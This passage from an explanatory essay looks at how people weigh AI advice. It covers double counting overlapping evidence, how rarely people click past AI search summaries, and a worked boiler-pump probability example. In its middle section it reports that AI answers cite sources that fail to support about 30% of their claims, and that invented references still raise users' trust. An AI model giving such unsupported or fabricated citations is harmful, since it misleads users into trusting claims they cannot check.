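| 0.95 | AI has fewer than 40 | Never | AI has more than 40 |

In every row, a strong enough AI does better alone than with the surveyor's help. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. This follows from the assumption that the person ignores the overlap completely and never learns. A surveyor who correctly accounted for the overlap could always do at least as well as the AI, so training and AI answers that separate new evidence from old could both keep her useful for longer.

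The radiology finding fits the prediction that AI can make people perform worse, but people can misuse advice in other ways, such as by ignoring it when it is right. Evidence for the three patterns must come from tasks where researchers have measured the overlap.

### How often people look behind an answer

The most direct way to avoid double counting is to find out where an answer came from. In a July 2025 Pew Research Center analysis cited by Aral and colleagues, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one.

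The summaries may not have caused the whole difference. People searching for a particular site usually click on it, and summaries appear much less often in those searches. Many people who don't click have no need to, like a tourist who only wants a museum's opening hours. But even if every click was an attempt to check the summary, people made no such attempt in more than nine visits in ten.

People who never open a link may still be influenced by it. In a large experiment by Aral's team, adding references to AI search results made people trust the results more, even when the references were wrong or invented. The effect was stronger among people with less education and people who did not work in technology. A 2025 audit found that about 30% of the individual claims made by even a leading system with web access were not supported by the sources it cited. References can therefore raise trust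 in claims they don't support, with hardly anyone noticing.

Opening the cited page protects her if the AI has misreported it, but not if the page itself is wrong. To guard against a wrong page, she needs a source that doesn't share its errors. If five AI models identify the pump as the problem and she is rightly 84% sure, agreement from a sixth model of the same kind lowers that figure slightly, to 83%. Agreement from a plumber who listens to the boiler, is right 80% of the time, and hasn't read the web page would instead raise it to 95%.
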